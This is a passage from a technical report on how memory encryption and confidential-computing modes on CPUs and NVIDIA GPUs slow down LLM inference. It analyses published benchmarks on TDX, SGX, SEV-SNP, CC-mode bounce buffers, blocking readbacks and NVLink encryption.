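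The KV cache needs more bookkeeping. The server could assign a new version number each time it gives a page to a new request. On a B200 with 70 GB of weights, the remaining 113 GB holds about 43,000 pages of 16 tokens if each page covers all 80 layers. At 8 bytes each, their version numbers would take about 0.34 MB, which could fit on the chip. The check would also have to include the number of tokens written to the page so far, or an attacker could restore an earlier, shorter version of it.

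*SILK* already keeps such a count on the chip, along with the state of each chain of checks. Its record for each stream of keys or values takes 348 bits, and the simulated chip has room for 1,024 records. A batch of 64 sequences with one stream of keys and one of values per layer would need 10,240 records, or about 0.45 MB. The chip has to move any records that don't fit to memory and protect them there, which adds traffic. This didn't happen in the timing tests, so the published overheads don't include that traffic.

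Every read also needs the right version number. On the simulated accelerators, a small processor or the controlling CPU supplies it when ordering a large transfer. Google's later TPUs should suit this approach, since software also manages their on-chip memory. On a GPU, thousands of threads issue their own small requests through a shared cache, so the hardware would have to look up a version number for each request. It could use the request's address to find the number in a small table that the serving software fills in, but the accelerator simulations don't test such a lookup.

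## Measurements on CPUs that encrypt their memory

The results so far come from calculations and simulators, but many server CPUs already encrypt their memory, so researchers can time a language model on them with and without protection. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software so that several customers can share one server. All three are trusted execution environments (TEEs), meant to stop the server's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. CPUs decode far more slowly than GPUs, but both read the weights from memory at every step, so timing CPUs does test decoding from encrypted memory. On a single processor, protection slowed decoding by about 5–11%, and encryption caused only part of that slowdown.

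### Integrity checks in current CPUs

These products encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a closely related mode and differ in how they detect tampering. None of them keeps version numbers or an integrity tree.

| Protection | What the CPU checks | Detects physical tampering | Detects physical replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX or SGX, logical integrity | One ownership bit per 64-byte line | No | No |
| TDX or SGX, cryptographic integrity | The same bit and a 28-bit tag | Partly | No |
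| SEV-SNP | A table of page owners | No | No |

The ownership bit records whether protected software wrote the line. If other software on the server overwrites the line, the bit changes and the next read by protected software fails. According to Intel, servers can store this bit beside the tag in the error-correction bits.

AMD's table has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*. Each entry lists the page's owner and the address at which the owner should see the page. The CPU checks the entry when it translates an address and caches the result, so most reads don't access the table. The check stops the host's software from swapping or replaying pages, but Asad and colleagues say the design doesn't cover attacks on the memory hardware.

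Intel removed the integrity tree from the server version of SGX and expected this to leave only a small encryption delay on each memory access (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

### Llama 2 in TDX and SGX

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues tested two servers, one with two 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processors and the other with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s. They ran Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Their software used AMX, the processors' built-in matrix units.

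The first tests used one 32-core processor, 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput with a batch of six requests, exploring four candidate continuations for each, and measured latency with a single request. The ranges below cover throughput and latency in both number formats.

| Comparison | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, compared with no virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
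| SGX, compared with no virtual machine | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, compared with no virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, compared with an ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |

Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1–13.1%. A system that searches a document database before answering ran 6–7% slower in TDX.

The overhead was much larger when the model ran across both processors. TDX added 12–24%, and SGX added up to 230%. The SGX figure must refer to time, since throughput can't fall by more than 100%, and it corresponds to a throughput loss of 70%.

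Chrapek and colleagues don't state which integrity mode was on. According to *Confidential VMs Explained*, by Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), TDX uses the 28-bit tags by default, so the tags were probably active in the TDX runs. In either mode, none of the slowdown comes from separate reads for tags, version numbers or tree nodes.

### Virtual machines, page size and placement

TDX runs the model in a virtual machine, which has its own addresses that the CPU must translate into physical ones. SGX doesn't need this extra translation, which helps explain why it was faster on one processor.

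Page size also affects address translation, because the CPU keeps recent translations in a small cache with one entry per page. The 14 GB of weights in the 16-bit 7B model fill 14 pages of 1 GB or about 6,700 pages of 2 MB. TDX used 2 MB pages even though Chrapek and colleagues had reserved 1 GB pages. In ordinary virtual machines running on both processors, the smaller pages added 3.2–5.2% overhead.

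On machines with two processors, speed also depends on where data is stored, because each processor has its own memory and reading the other's is slower. Software normally keeps data near the cores that use it, but the TDX software ignored instructions to do so. SGX presented all the memory as a single pool, so all the data could end up in one processor's memory. Data that crosses between the processors also needs encryption, and Johnson and colleagues describe full protection on that link, including against replay.

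Poor memory placement can slow a workload more than encryption does. When Chrapek and colleagues divided one processor's memory into zones, a setting meant to speed up machine learning, the overhead rose from about 5% to 42%. The encryption hadn't changed, but the TEE software didn't support the zones. Better software could therefore remove much of the slowdown seen in the larger configurations.

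With matched page sizes, TDX was still 4–10% slower than an ordinary virtual machine on two processors. That slowdown includes the effects of memory encryption, link encryption and poor placement. The 3–7% slowdown on one processor is a better estimate of the effect of memory encryption, but it also includes other TDX overheads.

The unprotected baseline may also have used encrypted memory. A server set up for TDX encrypts ordinary memory under a shared key unless the operator turns on a bypass, and Chrapek and colleagues don't say whether they turned it on. If they didn't, the comparison would leave out most of the overhead from encryption.

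### Memory speed with encryption on and off

Misono and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off all memory encryption for their ordinary virtual machines. They tested TDX on a Xeon from the same generation as those in the Llama 2 study, and SEV-SNP on an AMD EPYC 9654P.

| Measurement | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay for a random read | 16 ns | 16 ns |
| Bandwidth lost, reads only | 10.0% | 3.9% |
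| Bandwidth lost, four mixes of reads and writes | 7.0–8.3% | 0.4–9.1% |
| Average loss in a separate set of memory tests | 4.1% | 7.3% |

Decoding is almost entirely memory reads, so the 10.0% loss is the most relevant figure for TDX. Decoding that used all the available bandwidth would lose about 10% of its throughput. The 3–7% loss that Chrapek and colleagues found is lower, either because decoding doesn't always use the full bandwidth or because their baseline was already encrypted.

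It may seem odd that bandwidth fell when encryption adds no bytes. One likely reason is that a CPU can have only a limited number of reads in progress:

bandwidth = bytes in progress ÷ time per read

If a read normally takes 120 nanoseconds and encryption adds 16, the same number of reads delivers 12% less data per second. The added delay can't fully explain the loss of read bandwidth, because SEV-SNP added the same delay and lost much less.

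Other experiments come closer to measuring encryption by itself. In *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, Wang, Kotra and colleagues switched encryption on and off on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 and found that it added 10 nanoseconds to each memory access. Graph searches and other programs with irregular access patterns ran 9% slower on average, because they often have to finish one read before they know where to read next. Programs with regular access patterns slowed by only 3.4% in simulation, because the CPU can fetch their data before they need it. Decode reads the model's weights in order, so it should behave more like the regular programs.

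Adding integrity tags doesn't seem to increase the delay much. *TME-Box* (2024) reports at most 6.8 nanoseconds of extra delay with both encryption and integrity checking on. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the result is consistent with Intel's explanation that the tags arrive with the data.

### Slowdowns that have nothing to do with memory

Other overheads can easily be mistaken for the effect of encryption. In the largest virtual machines that Misono and colleagues tested, BERT's throughput fell by 18% in TDX and 16% in SEV-SNP, more than any of the bandwidth losses. They traced most of this drop to idle threads. When a thread has to wait, the virtual machine hands control back to the host, and that switch takes about three to six times as long in a protected machine. Keeping idle cores awake reduced the losses to 4.3% and 2.3%, but it also kept those cores busy all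 the time.

A protected virtual machine must also accept each page of memory before its first use. With TDX, filling 32 GB for the first time took 29 seconds instead of 15. This delay occurs once, when the server loads the model, and later use of the same memory showed less than a 5% difference.

More recent tests add little evidence about decoding. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports an average overhead of 0.77% for SEV-SNP, but it tested a small portable program, not a language model. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) compares language models running on a CPU in TDX and in ordinary software containers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ran more than twice as fast in TDX, while one with 14 billion ran slower. Encryption can't double a model's speed, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way,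 and the comparison can't isolate the effect of TDX.

### Batch size and prompt length

If memory encryption causes much of the slowdown, the overhead should shrink when arithmetic limits throughput. Chrapek and colleagues found this pattern when they increased the batch size on one 60-core processor, with 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. With 8-bit numbers, the TDX overhead fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch of 64, where throughput stopped rising. With 16-bit numbers, throughput levelled off at a batch of about 512, and the overhead fell from 7–10% to 4–7%. The 16-bit decline wasn't steady, since the overhead had already dropped to 2% at a batch of 64.

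These figures compare TDX with no virtual machine, so some overhead should remain even when the processor has spare memory bandwidth. Latency on two processors showed no such clear trend, probably because larger batches also send more data over the encrypted link.

Longer prompts reduced the overhead at first because they gave the matrix units more work. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the overhead rose again because the KV cache no longer fit in the processor's own caches and each new token caused more reads from memory. Long contexts can therefore bring back the overhead that a larger batch removes, which is consistent with the calculations for GPUs.

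Timings inside the model support the same conclusion. Chrapek and colleagues measured each part of a layer and found that attention and one of the large matrix multiplications added the most time under TDX. Both move a lot of data. The steps that normalise a layer's values had higher percentage overheads, but they took only 3% of the layer's time.

The overhead rises as decoding becomes more memory-bound, but it stays moderate. Even in the memory-bound cases on one processor, it was mostly within about 11%, far below the losses in simulations of GPUs with CPU-style integrity trees.

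### Cost compared with a confidential GPU

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the cost of running Llama 2 7B in TDX and on an H100 in confidential-computing mode, using Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity). For small batches, generating a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the H100, which was much faster but also far more expensive per hour.

The CPU's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, and at smaller batches when prompts were longer. At a batch size of four, doubling the input length turned an 86% advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage. A frontier developer serves many users at once, often with long prompts, so at these prices it has little reason to move from GPUs to CPUs. The comparison is more useful to someone who runs a small model for a few users and wants encrypted memory, which the H100 lacks.

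### From server memory to HBM

The CPU results show that direct encryption can run in a shipping product with a modest effect on decoding. None of the CPUs tested fetches tags separately or protects its memory against physical replay, so the measurements can't confirm the higher overheads simulated for those features. They also don't cover training or mixture-of-experts models.

GPUs also have much more memory bandwidth than these CPUs. Each Xeon in the Llama 2 study had eight memory modules, with a combined peak of about 307 GB/s if each module had its own channel. The EPYC that Misono and colleagues used had twelve, for about 461 GB/s. A B200 has 8 TB/s, 26 times the Xeon's bandwidth, and Rubin has 22 TB/s, 72 times the Xeon's. At 16 GB/s per AES engine, encrypting memory traffic at peak bandwidth takes 20 engines on one Xeon and 500 on a B200.

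The load on each channel differs much less, at about 38 GB/s on the Xeon and 62 GB/s on the B200, so a GPU designer would mostly need many more copies of the same circuits. The chip must also keep more reads in progress to make up for the cipher's delay. To cover an extra 10 nanoseconds at full bandwidth, the Xeon needs another 3 KB of data on the way from memory, while a B200 would need another 80 KB. Without room for those extra reads, the GPU could fall short of its peak bandwidth even if it had enough encryption engines.

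## Benchmarks of single GPUs in confidential-computing mode

Several groups have timed language models on a single GPU with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode (CC mode) on and off. The loss of throughput ranged from none measurable to more than half. The data-centre GPUs they tested appear to keep HBM in plaintext, so these losses come mainly from communication between the CPU and the GPU. They are therefore not directly comparable with the slowdown of about 5–11% that protection caused in decoding on a single CPU.

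### Plaintext in HBM

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) states that a firewall protects GPU memory in CC mode and that traffic between the GPU and its HBM is not encrypted. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog) describes the GPU decrypting data as it arrives from the CPU and storing it in HBM as plaintext. Yang and Jog add that NVIDIA considers attacks on HBM hypothetical and excludes them from its threat model. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also states that HBM is unencrypted on both Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell.

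Chrapek and colleagues state that Blackwell encrypts HBM, and Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory. However, Asad and Grunseid's list of what CC mode encrypts includes transfers between the CPU and GPU, commands from the CPU, and NVLink traffic, but not HBM.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that whether a GPU encrypts its memory depends on the type of memory. NVIDIA (2025) states in the release notes for its confidential-computing software that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its GDDR7 memory, which sits outside the GPU's package. The entries for the B200 and Hopper GPUs describe the same encrypted transfers to and from the CPU but don't mention memory encryption. This would make sense if NVIDIA trusts everything inside the package, where those GPUs' memory sits. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the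 system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or access control.

The benchmarks on Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs can't show how much encrypting HBM would slow decoding, and they include no memory traffic from integrity tags. Protection is also turned on for the CPU and GPU together, so some of the performance loss may come from the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU.

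Results from the RTX PRO 6000 put a rough upper limit on the throughput lost to memory encryption. Yin and Wang found that a workload lost about 10% of its throughput on this card, compared with about 26% on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU with HBM. Encryption can account for at most that 10%, and the CPU link probably caused part of it. This limit assumes that the card encrypts its memory only in CC mode. Measuring the card's memory speed with CC mode on and off would be more informative.

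### Encrypted commands

A GPU depends on the CPU for instructions throughout decode. Normally it reads commands and data directly from the CPU's memory. In CC mode the CPU hardware blocks that access, so the NVIDIA driver passes everything through the shared host memory mentioned earlier, called a bounce buffer. A decode step then works as follows:

1. The CPU encrypts small inputs, such as the positions of the new tokens, and places them in the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches and decrypts them.
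2. The CPU sends commands to start each calculation over an encrypted channel.
3. The GPU runs the model on plaintext in HBM and chooses the next tokens.
4. The GPU encrypts those tokens and copies them to the bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts them.

Each exchange carries very little data but has a fixed delay. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential-computing mode and 3.45 microseconds without it. Verma and Drean measured an increase from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300. On Hopper GPUs, the time only doubled.

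These delays add up quickly when steps are short. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on one B200 using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. With a batch of eight requests, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step therefore took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. They explain the extra 2.28 milliseconds as about 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. Because the added time is the same however long the step is,

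throughput loss = added time ÷ (normal step time + added time)

which gives 34% here.

A CUDA graph can remove most of these commands by recording a sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can then launch with one command. vLLM already used graphs in this test, but it split the model at every attention layer, so each step still needed many launches. To test how much a single graph could help, Asad and Grunseid wrote a synthetic decode step with 36 layers and about 181 launches.

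| Synthetic step | CC mode off | CC mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 times |

With separate launches, CC mode added about 20.5 microseconds per launch, compared with the 12 measured for a single command. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor, and multiplying it by the number of commands can evidently give too low an estimate. The single-graph result is also better than most servers are likely to achieve, because real serving software rarely captures a whole step in one graph.

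### The blocking readback

The CPU needs the chosen tokens before it can send them to users or decide which requests have finished. Serving software usually hides the delay of copying them from the GPU: it requests the copy, then prepares the next step without waiting for the tokens to arrive. In CC mode, the copy request blocks the CPU thread that made it. If that thread also runs the scheduler, the next step isn't ready when the GPU finishes the current one, and the GPU sits idle.

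Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of confidential-computing mode on Qwen3-8B, running on a B200 with an unmodified version of the serving program SGLang. Throughput fell by 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 38.9% with 64. With 64 requests, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and GPU utilisation dropped from 74% to 57%. Power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU spent more time waiting.

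The remedy is to have a separate worker thread make the copy, so that the scheduler can continue while the worker waits. With this change and others, Asad and Grunseid found losses between −0.2% and 0.6% for 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, which is within measurement noise. Across ten other combinations of prompt and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the maximum was 6.5%.

However, that test used Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large as the one that lost 34–39%. The larger model's steps take longer, so the loss would have been smaller even without the fix. Another test gives better evidence that the fix works. In it, the worker thread cut the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. The paper doesn't name the model used in that test, but 5.63 milliseconds is close to the unprotected time for Qwen3-8B.

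A simpler remedy is to turn off overlapping, so that the CPU finishes with one step before preparing the next. Yin and Wang tried this on a B300 running Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM with 128 simultaneous requests.

| Scheduling | Tokens per second, CC mode off | Tokens per second, CC mode on | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Sequential | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

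Overlapping usually raises throughput but lowers it in CC mode. An operator without CC mode would use the faster default, so the fair comparison is between 4,104 tokens per second with CC mode and 4,522 without it, a loss of 9.2%.

Yin and Wang also wrote a worker-thread patch of about 30 lines for vLLM. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput in CC mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 with CC mode off. They say the patch closes up to 92% of the gap, but by these figures it closed about half, bringing throughput to 92% of the level with CC mode off. They returned the hardware before they could repeat the test, but the same idea improved throughput on an H200, a Hopper GPU, by 6–7%.

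Some delay remains even without overlapping. In Yin and Wang's sequential test, CC mode added 0.36 ms to each step. Asad and Grunseid measured an added 0.33 to 0.36 ms with 16 to 64 requests on a Nemotron model whose design rules out overlapping, and throughput fell by 1.7–2.8%. The agreement may be partly chance, since the GPUs, models and software differed. An added 0.36 ms would reduce throughput by 4% in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8.75 ms step.

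### Conflicting diagnoses

Yin and Wang profiled vLLM running Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests. CC mode raised the time per output token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. One type of operation, which allocates a small piece of memory and copies it to the GPU, accounted for 8.1 of the 8.7 added milliseconds. It ran about six times per step and took 1,389 microseconds on average instead of 32. Yin and Wang don't think encrypted commands explain the slowdown they saw in vLLM.

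Those copies probably spent most of that time waiting. Yin and Wang estimate the fixed delay of a copy at about 330 microseconds, but in a separate test, copying 32 bytes from the GPU took only 40 microseconds. Copies within one GPU program go through a shared secure channel one at a time, so a small copy may have to wait behind others. Patches that reused memory or combined copies changed the step time by at most 1 millisecond, whereas sequential scheduling removed most of the slowdown.

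The two explanations may apply to different conditions. At a batch of eight, a step takes a few milliseconds, so the CPU has little time to send commands in advance. At 128 requests, the GPU is busy for more than 20 milliseconds, so the CPU has more time to do this. Asad and Grunseid's explanation is also less certain than their calculation makes it appear, because they obtained the figure of 185 commands by dividing the added time by 12 microseconds, and later in the paper they compare the same vLLM result to the losses from blocking readbacks.

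### Results from complete servers

Most of the published benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which runs a confidential cloud. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, also in the field. All three companies report large losses with unmodified software, even though they have reason to show that the overhead is manageable.

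*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of three models, also came partly from Phala. The IOG Foundation and io.net, which rents out GPUs, funded it. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, Mozilla's advertising business, rented an H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested an H200 while evaluating security software from Scontain, which employs some of them.

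The table gives throughput losses for a single GPU. Where a study reported a different measure, the figure is a conversion.

| Study | GPU and software | Model | Load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 request | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | Maximum | 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 request | 8.8% |
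| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | Batch of 64 | 26% or 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, vLLM | Qwen3.5-9B | Batch of 8 | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unmodified SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 at once | Under 1% |
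| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 31B | 128 at once | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Not given | 27.6% |
| Verma and Drean | B300, vLLM | Gemma 4 31B | 8 at once | 11–22% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the lower, protected throughput, so the losses relative to the unprotected run are smaller. Schambach and colleagues report a 35.0% overhead in throughput and a 35.2% overhead in the time between tokens at a batch size of 64. These can't both be relative to the unprotected run, since a 35% throughput loss would make the time between tokens about 54% longer. The throughput loss is therefore 26% or 35%, depending on the base they used. For a single request, it is 39% or 63%.

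Yin and Wang summarize the B300's loss as 13–27%, but some of their results fall outside that range. The loss was only 1.1% in a test at 1.19 requests per second, because the server had idle time in either mode. It was 36–41% for DeepSeek V4 Flash with 8,000-token prompts. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The choice of serving software can matter more than the choice of GPU. Verma and Drean tested the same Gemma model on a B300 with TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, which NVIDIA had optimised for CC mode, and with vLLM, which had not been adapted to it. Across their tests, CC mode added as little as about 1% to the time per token with the optimised programs. With vLLM, it added about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load, though the light-load result comes from a server with eight GPUs.

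Park and Thans (2026), in the university study *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, found lower overhead with vLLM (1–13%) than with SGLang (3–66%), the reverse of Verma and Drean's ranking. The results may not conflict, since Verma and Drean used a version of SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes. CC-mode benchmarks depend partly on the software version, so old results are a poor guide to a new deployment.

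Park and Thans also found that total latency often rose by twice as much as the throughput results suggested, because slower processing lengthens the queue of waiting requests. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect when they increased the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput stopped rising at about 32 requests in CC mode and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, only the server in CC mode had reached its limit, so its median time to first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without CC mode.

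### Batch size, model size and speculative decoding

A larger batch usually reduces the percentage loss because it makes each step longer without adding many commands. If the 2.28 milliseconds added in Asad and Grunseid's example stayed the same while the normal step grew from 4.51 to 20 milliseconds, the loss would fall from 34% to 10%. Longer prompts help for the same reason. Verma and Drean found that the loss for Gemma 4 31B fell from 22% with 128 tokens of input and output to 11% with 8,192 tokens of input and 512 of output.

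The loss from a blocking readback doesn't shrink this way. In the test of unmodified SGLang, the loss rose slightly as the number of requests grew. One likely reason is that the scheduler has more work for a larger batch, and all of that work now delays the GPU.

Larger models also have longer steps. Llama 3 70B has nearly nine times the parameters of the 8B version but only two and a half times as many layers, so it has many more weights per command. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a throughput overhead of 8% for the 8B model and 1% for the 70B model.

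Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern, with almost no loss for the 70B model on an H100, but their software was too slow for this to be strong evidence. The unprotected server produced only 2.5 tokens per second, although the GPU could read the model's roughly 35 GB of 4-bit weights from memory more than 100 times per second. At 2.5 tokens per second, a few extra milliseconds per step would barely have changed the result.

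A model's total parameter count can also be a poor guide to how much performance it loses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral 7B, although it is four times as large. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it does less work per token than Mistral. On the B300, the two mixture-of-experts models in Yin and Wang's main comparison lost 25–28%, while the two dense models lost 13–14%. Yin and Wang attribute the difference to small, frequent exchanges with the CPU when the model chooses its experts.

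Faster GPUs make the percentage loss larger by shortening the part of each step that CC mode doesn't affect. This helps explain why Blackwell often has higher overhead than Hopper even though its calculations run at full speed. Without changes to the software or the CPU link, an even faster GPU such as Rubin could lose a larger share of its throughput.

Speculative decoding increases the overhead of CC mode. A fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, which produces more tokens per pass through the main model but requires extra exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. In Yin and Wang's worst serving result, which also involved speculative decoding, GLM-4.7-Flash ran 2.42 times slower in CC mode when processing one request at a time, a throughput loss of 59%. Speculative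 decoding may still be worth using in CC mode, but an operator would have to test whether it still improves performance.

### Memory speed inside the GPU

Work that stays on the GPU runs at almost normal speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 0.998 times their unprotected speed. A single CUDA graph of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds in CC mode and 7.03 seconds without it.

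Matrix multiplication mostly tests arithmetic, though, and decode depends on memory bandwidth. In Yin and Wang's 1 GiB memory test, bandwidth fell 8.8% in CC mode, from 3,156 to 2,879 GB/s. If CC mode slowed all memory access by that much, fully memory-bound decoding would lose about 9% of its throughput, and no change to the serving software could recover it.

There are good reasons to doubt that CC mode slowed the memory itself. The result comes from a single run, and even with CC mode off, the speed was well under half of the 8 TB/s that Blackwell's memory can deliver. A longer delay in starting the test could also explain the difference. Reading 1 GiB takes 0.34 milliseconds at the higher speed and 0.37 at the lower one, a gap of 33 microseconds. On the same type of GPU, Verma and Drean found that CC mode added 41 microseconds to launching an operation and waiting for it to finish.

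The patched test of Qwen2.5-72B also suggests that memory runs at nearly full speed. Decoding a single request with such a large model should depend heavily on memory bandwidth, yet CC mode had no measurable effect. A repeated test with tens of gigabytes of data would reduce the influence of launch delays and give a clearer answer.

CC mode takes up little of the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves 700 MB on a B200, far less than the roughly 20 GB that 8-byte tags on 64-byte blocks would need.

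### Loading models and moving the KV cache

The link between the CPU and GPU becomes a bottleneck when large amounts of data have to cross it. Yin and Wang measured transfers to a B300 at 11.3 GB/s in CC mode and 55.5 GB/s without it. Asad and Grunseid traced a similar limit on the B200 to the CPU, where only about one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Opening more parallel streams within one program didn't help in Yin and Wang's tests, but opening 24 separate GPU contexts, each with its own secure channel, raised the speed on the RTX PRO 6000 from about 5 to 35 GB/s.

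Programmers normally speed up transfers by "pinning" memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean found that CC mode made pinned transfers slower than ordinary ones. Pinned transfers fell from 55.7 GB/s to 4–11 GB/s, while ordinary transfers fell from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s.

Slow model loading delays a server only at start-up if the model then stays on the GPU. With vLLM's default loader, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds to load onto a B300 in CC mode. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several GPU contexts in advance and loading through all of them. Both times are for CC mode, so the 34-fold slowdown they report shows how inefficient the default loader was. At 11.3 GB/s, the 59 GiB of weights would cross the link in less than 6 seconds.

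The delay matters more if one GPU switches between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 shared among three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, loaded one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher without CC mode, so CC mode reduced it by 31–41%. With a time limit of 40 seconds, the server completed about 50% of requests in time with CC mode on and about 70% with it off. A frontier developer that dedicates GPUs to one busy model would mostly avoid this loss.

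The KV cache can also cross the link during normal service. Some servers move the cache of an inactive conversation to the CPU's memory and restore it when the user returns, which avoids running prefill again. Yin and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5-3B and about 1.1 GiB of cache per request. CC mode raised the time to first token by 131% on the B300, from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and by 43% on the RTX PRO 6000.

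Slower copying accounts for only about 84 of the 530 milliseconds of delay that CC mode added on the B300. At the measured speeds, moving 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds without CC mode and 105 with it. Most of the remaining delay probably came from competition with the scheduler's own transfers, because sequential scheduling brought the time in CC mode down to 413 milliseconds.

Restoring the cache may not always be worthwhile. Park and Thans found that swapping it through the CPU could make requests take up to 50% longer than recomputing it. Yin and Wang instead changed vLLM to save only the parts of the cache that had occurred at least twice. On the RTX PRO 6000, this cut the data sent to the CPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

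### Profiling and better links

CC mode makes performance problems harder to diagnose because it restricts the usual measuring tools. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU operations in CC mode to avoid leaking protected data. The standard timers for GPU events can return negative times. Asad and Grunseid describe the restriction on timers as deliberate, since precise timings could reveal secrets, but NVIDIA's release notes leave open supporting the timers later.

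The missing timers can slow the model itself, because serving software often times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest. False timings can lead it to choose a slow one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a fix that uses a different clock on the GPU. It also describes the worker thread for readbacks and wider use of CUDA graphs.

Researchers also have to infer much of what happens inside the GPU from timings on the CPU, which may be why they disagree about the causes of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid had to use a debugging mode to trace individual commands, and they excluded those runs from their throughput results because tracing slows the GPU. They also restarted the machine between tests; in an early run without a restart, a workload with a true loss of 2% appeared to lose 16%.

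A longer-term solution is to remove the bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a standard, TDISP, that lets a GPU exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine over a hardware-encrypted link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid note that their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. TDISP would reduce the overhead of the CPU-GPU link, but it would not encrypt HBM.

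## Benchmarks of multi-GPU serving and training

Frontier models usually run on several GPUs, because the weights don't fit on one or because one would answer too slowly. The GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink, so CC mode has a second kind of link to protect. In tests on eight GPUs, the loss of serving throughput ranged from none measurable to more than half. In training, throughput fell by 10% to 32%.

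### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper GPUs don't encrypt NVLink. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns a whole group of GPUs to one customer and, according to Yin and Wang, treats the links between them as private. Blackwell encrypts the links. Circuits in the links do this at or near full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The feature became available after the chips did, as NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver list the B200 under single-GPU use, and a user in the thread confirmed a working eight-GPU system with the 590 driver.

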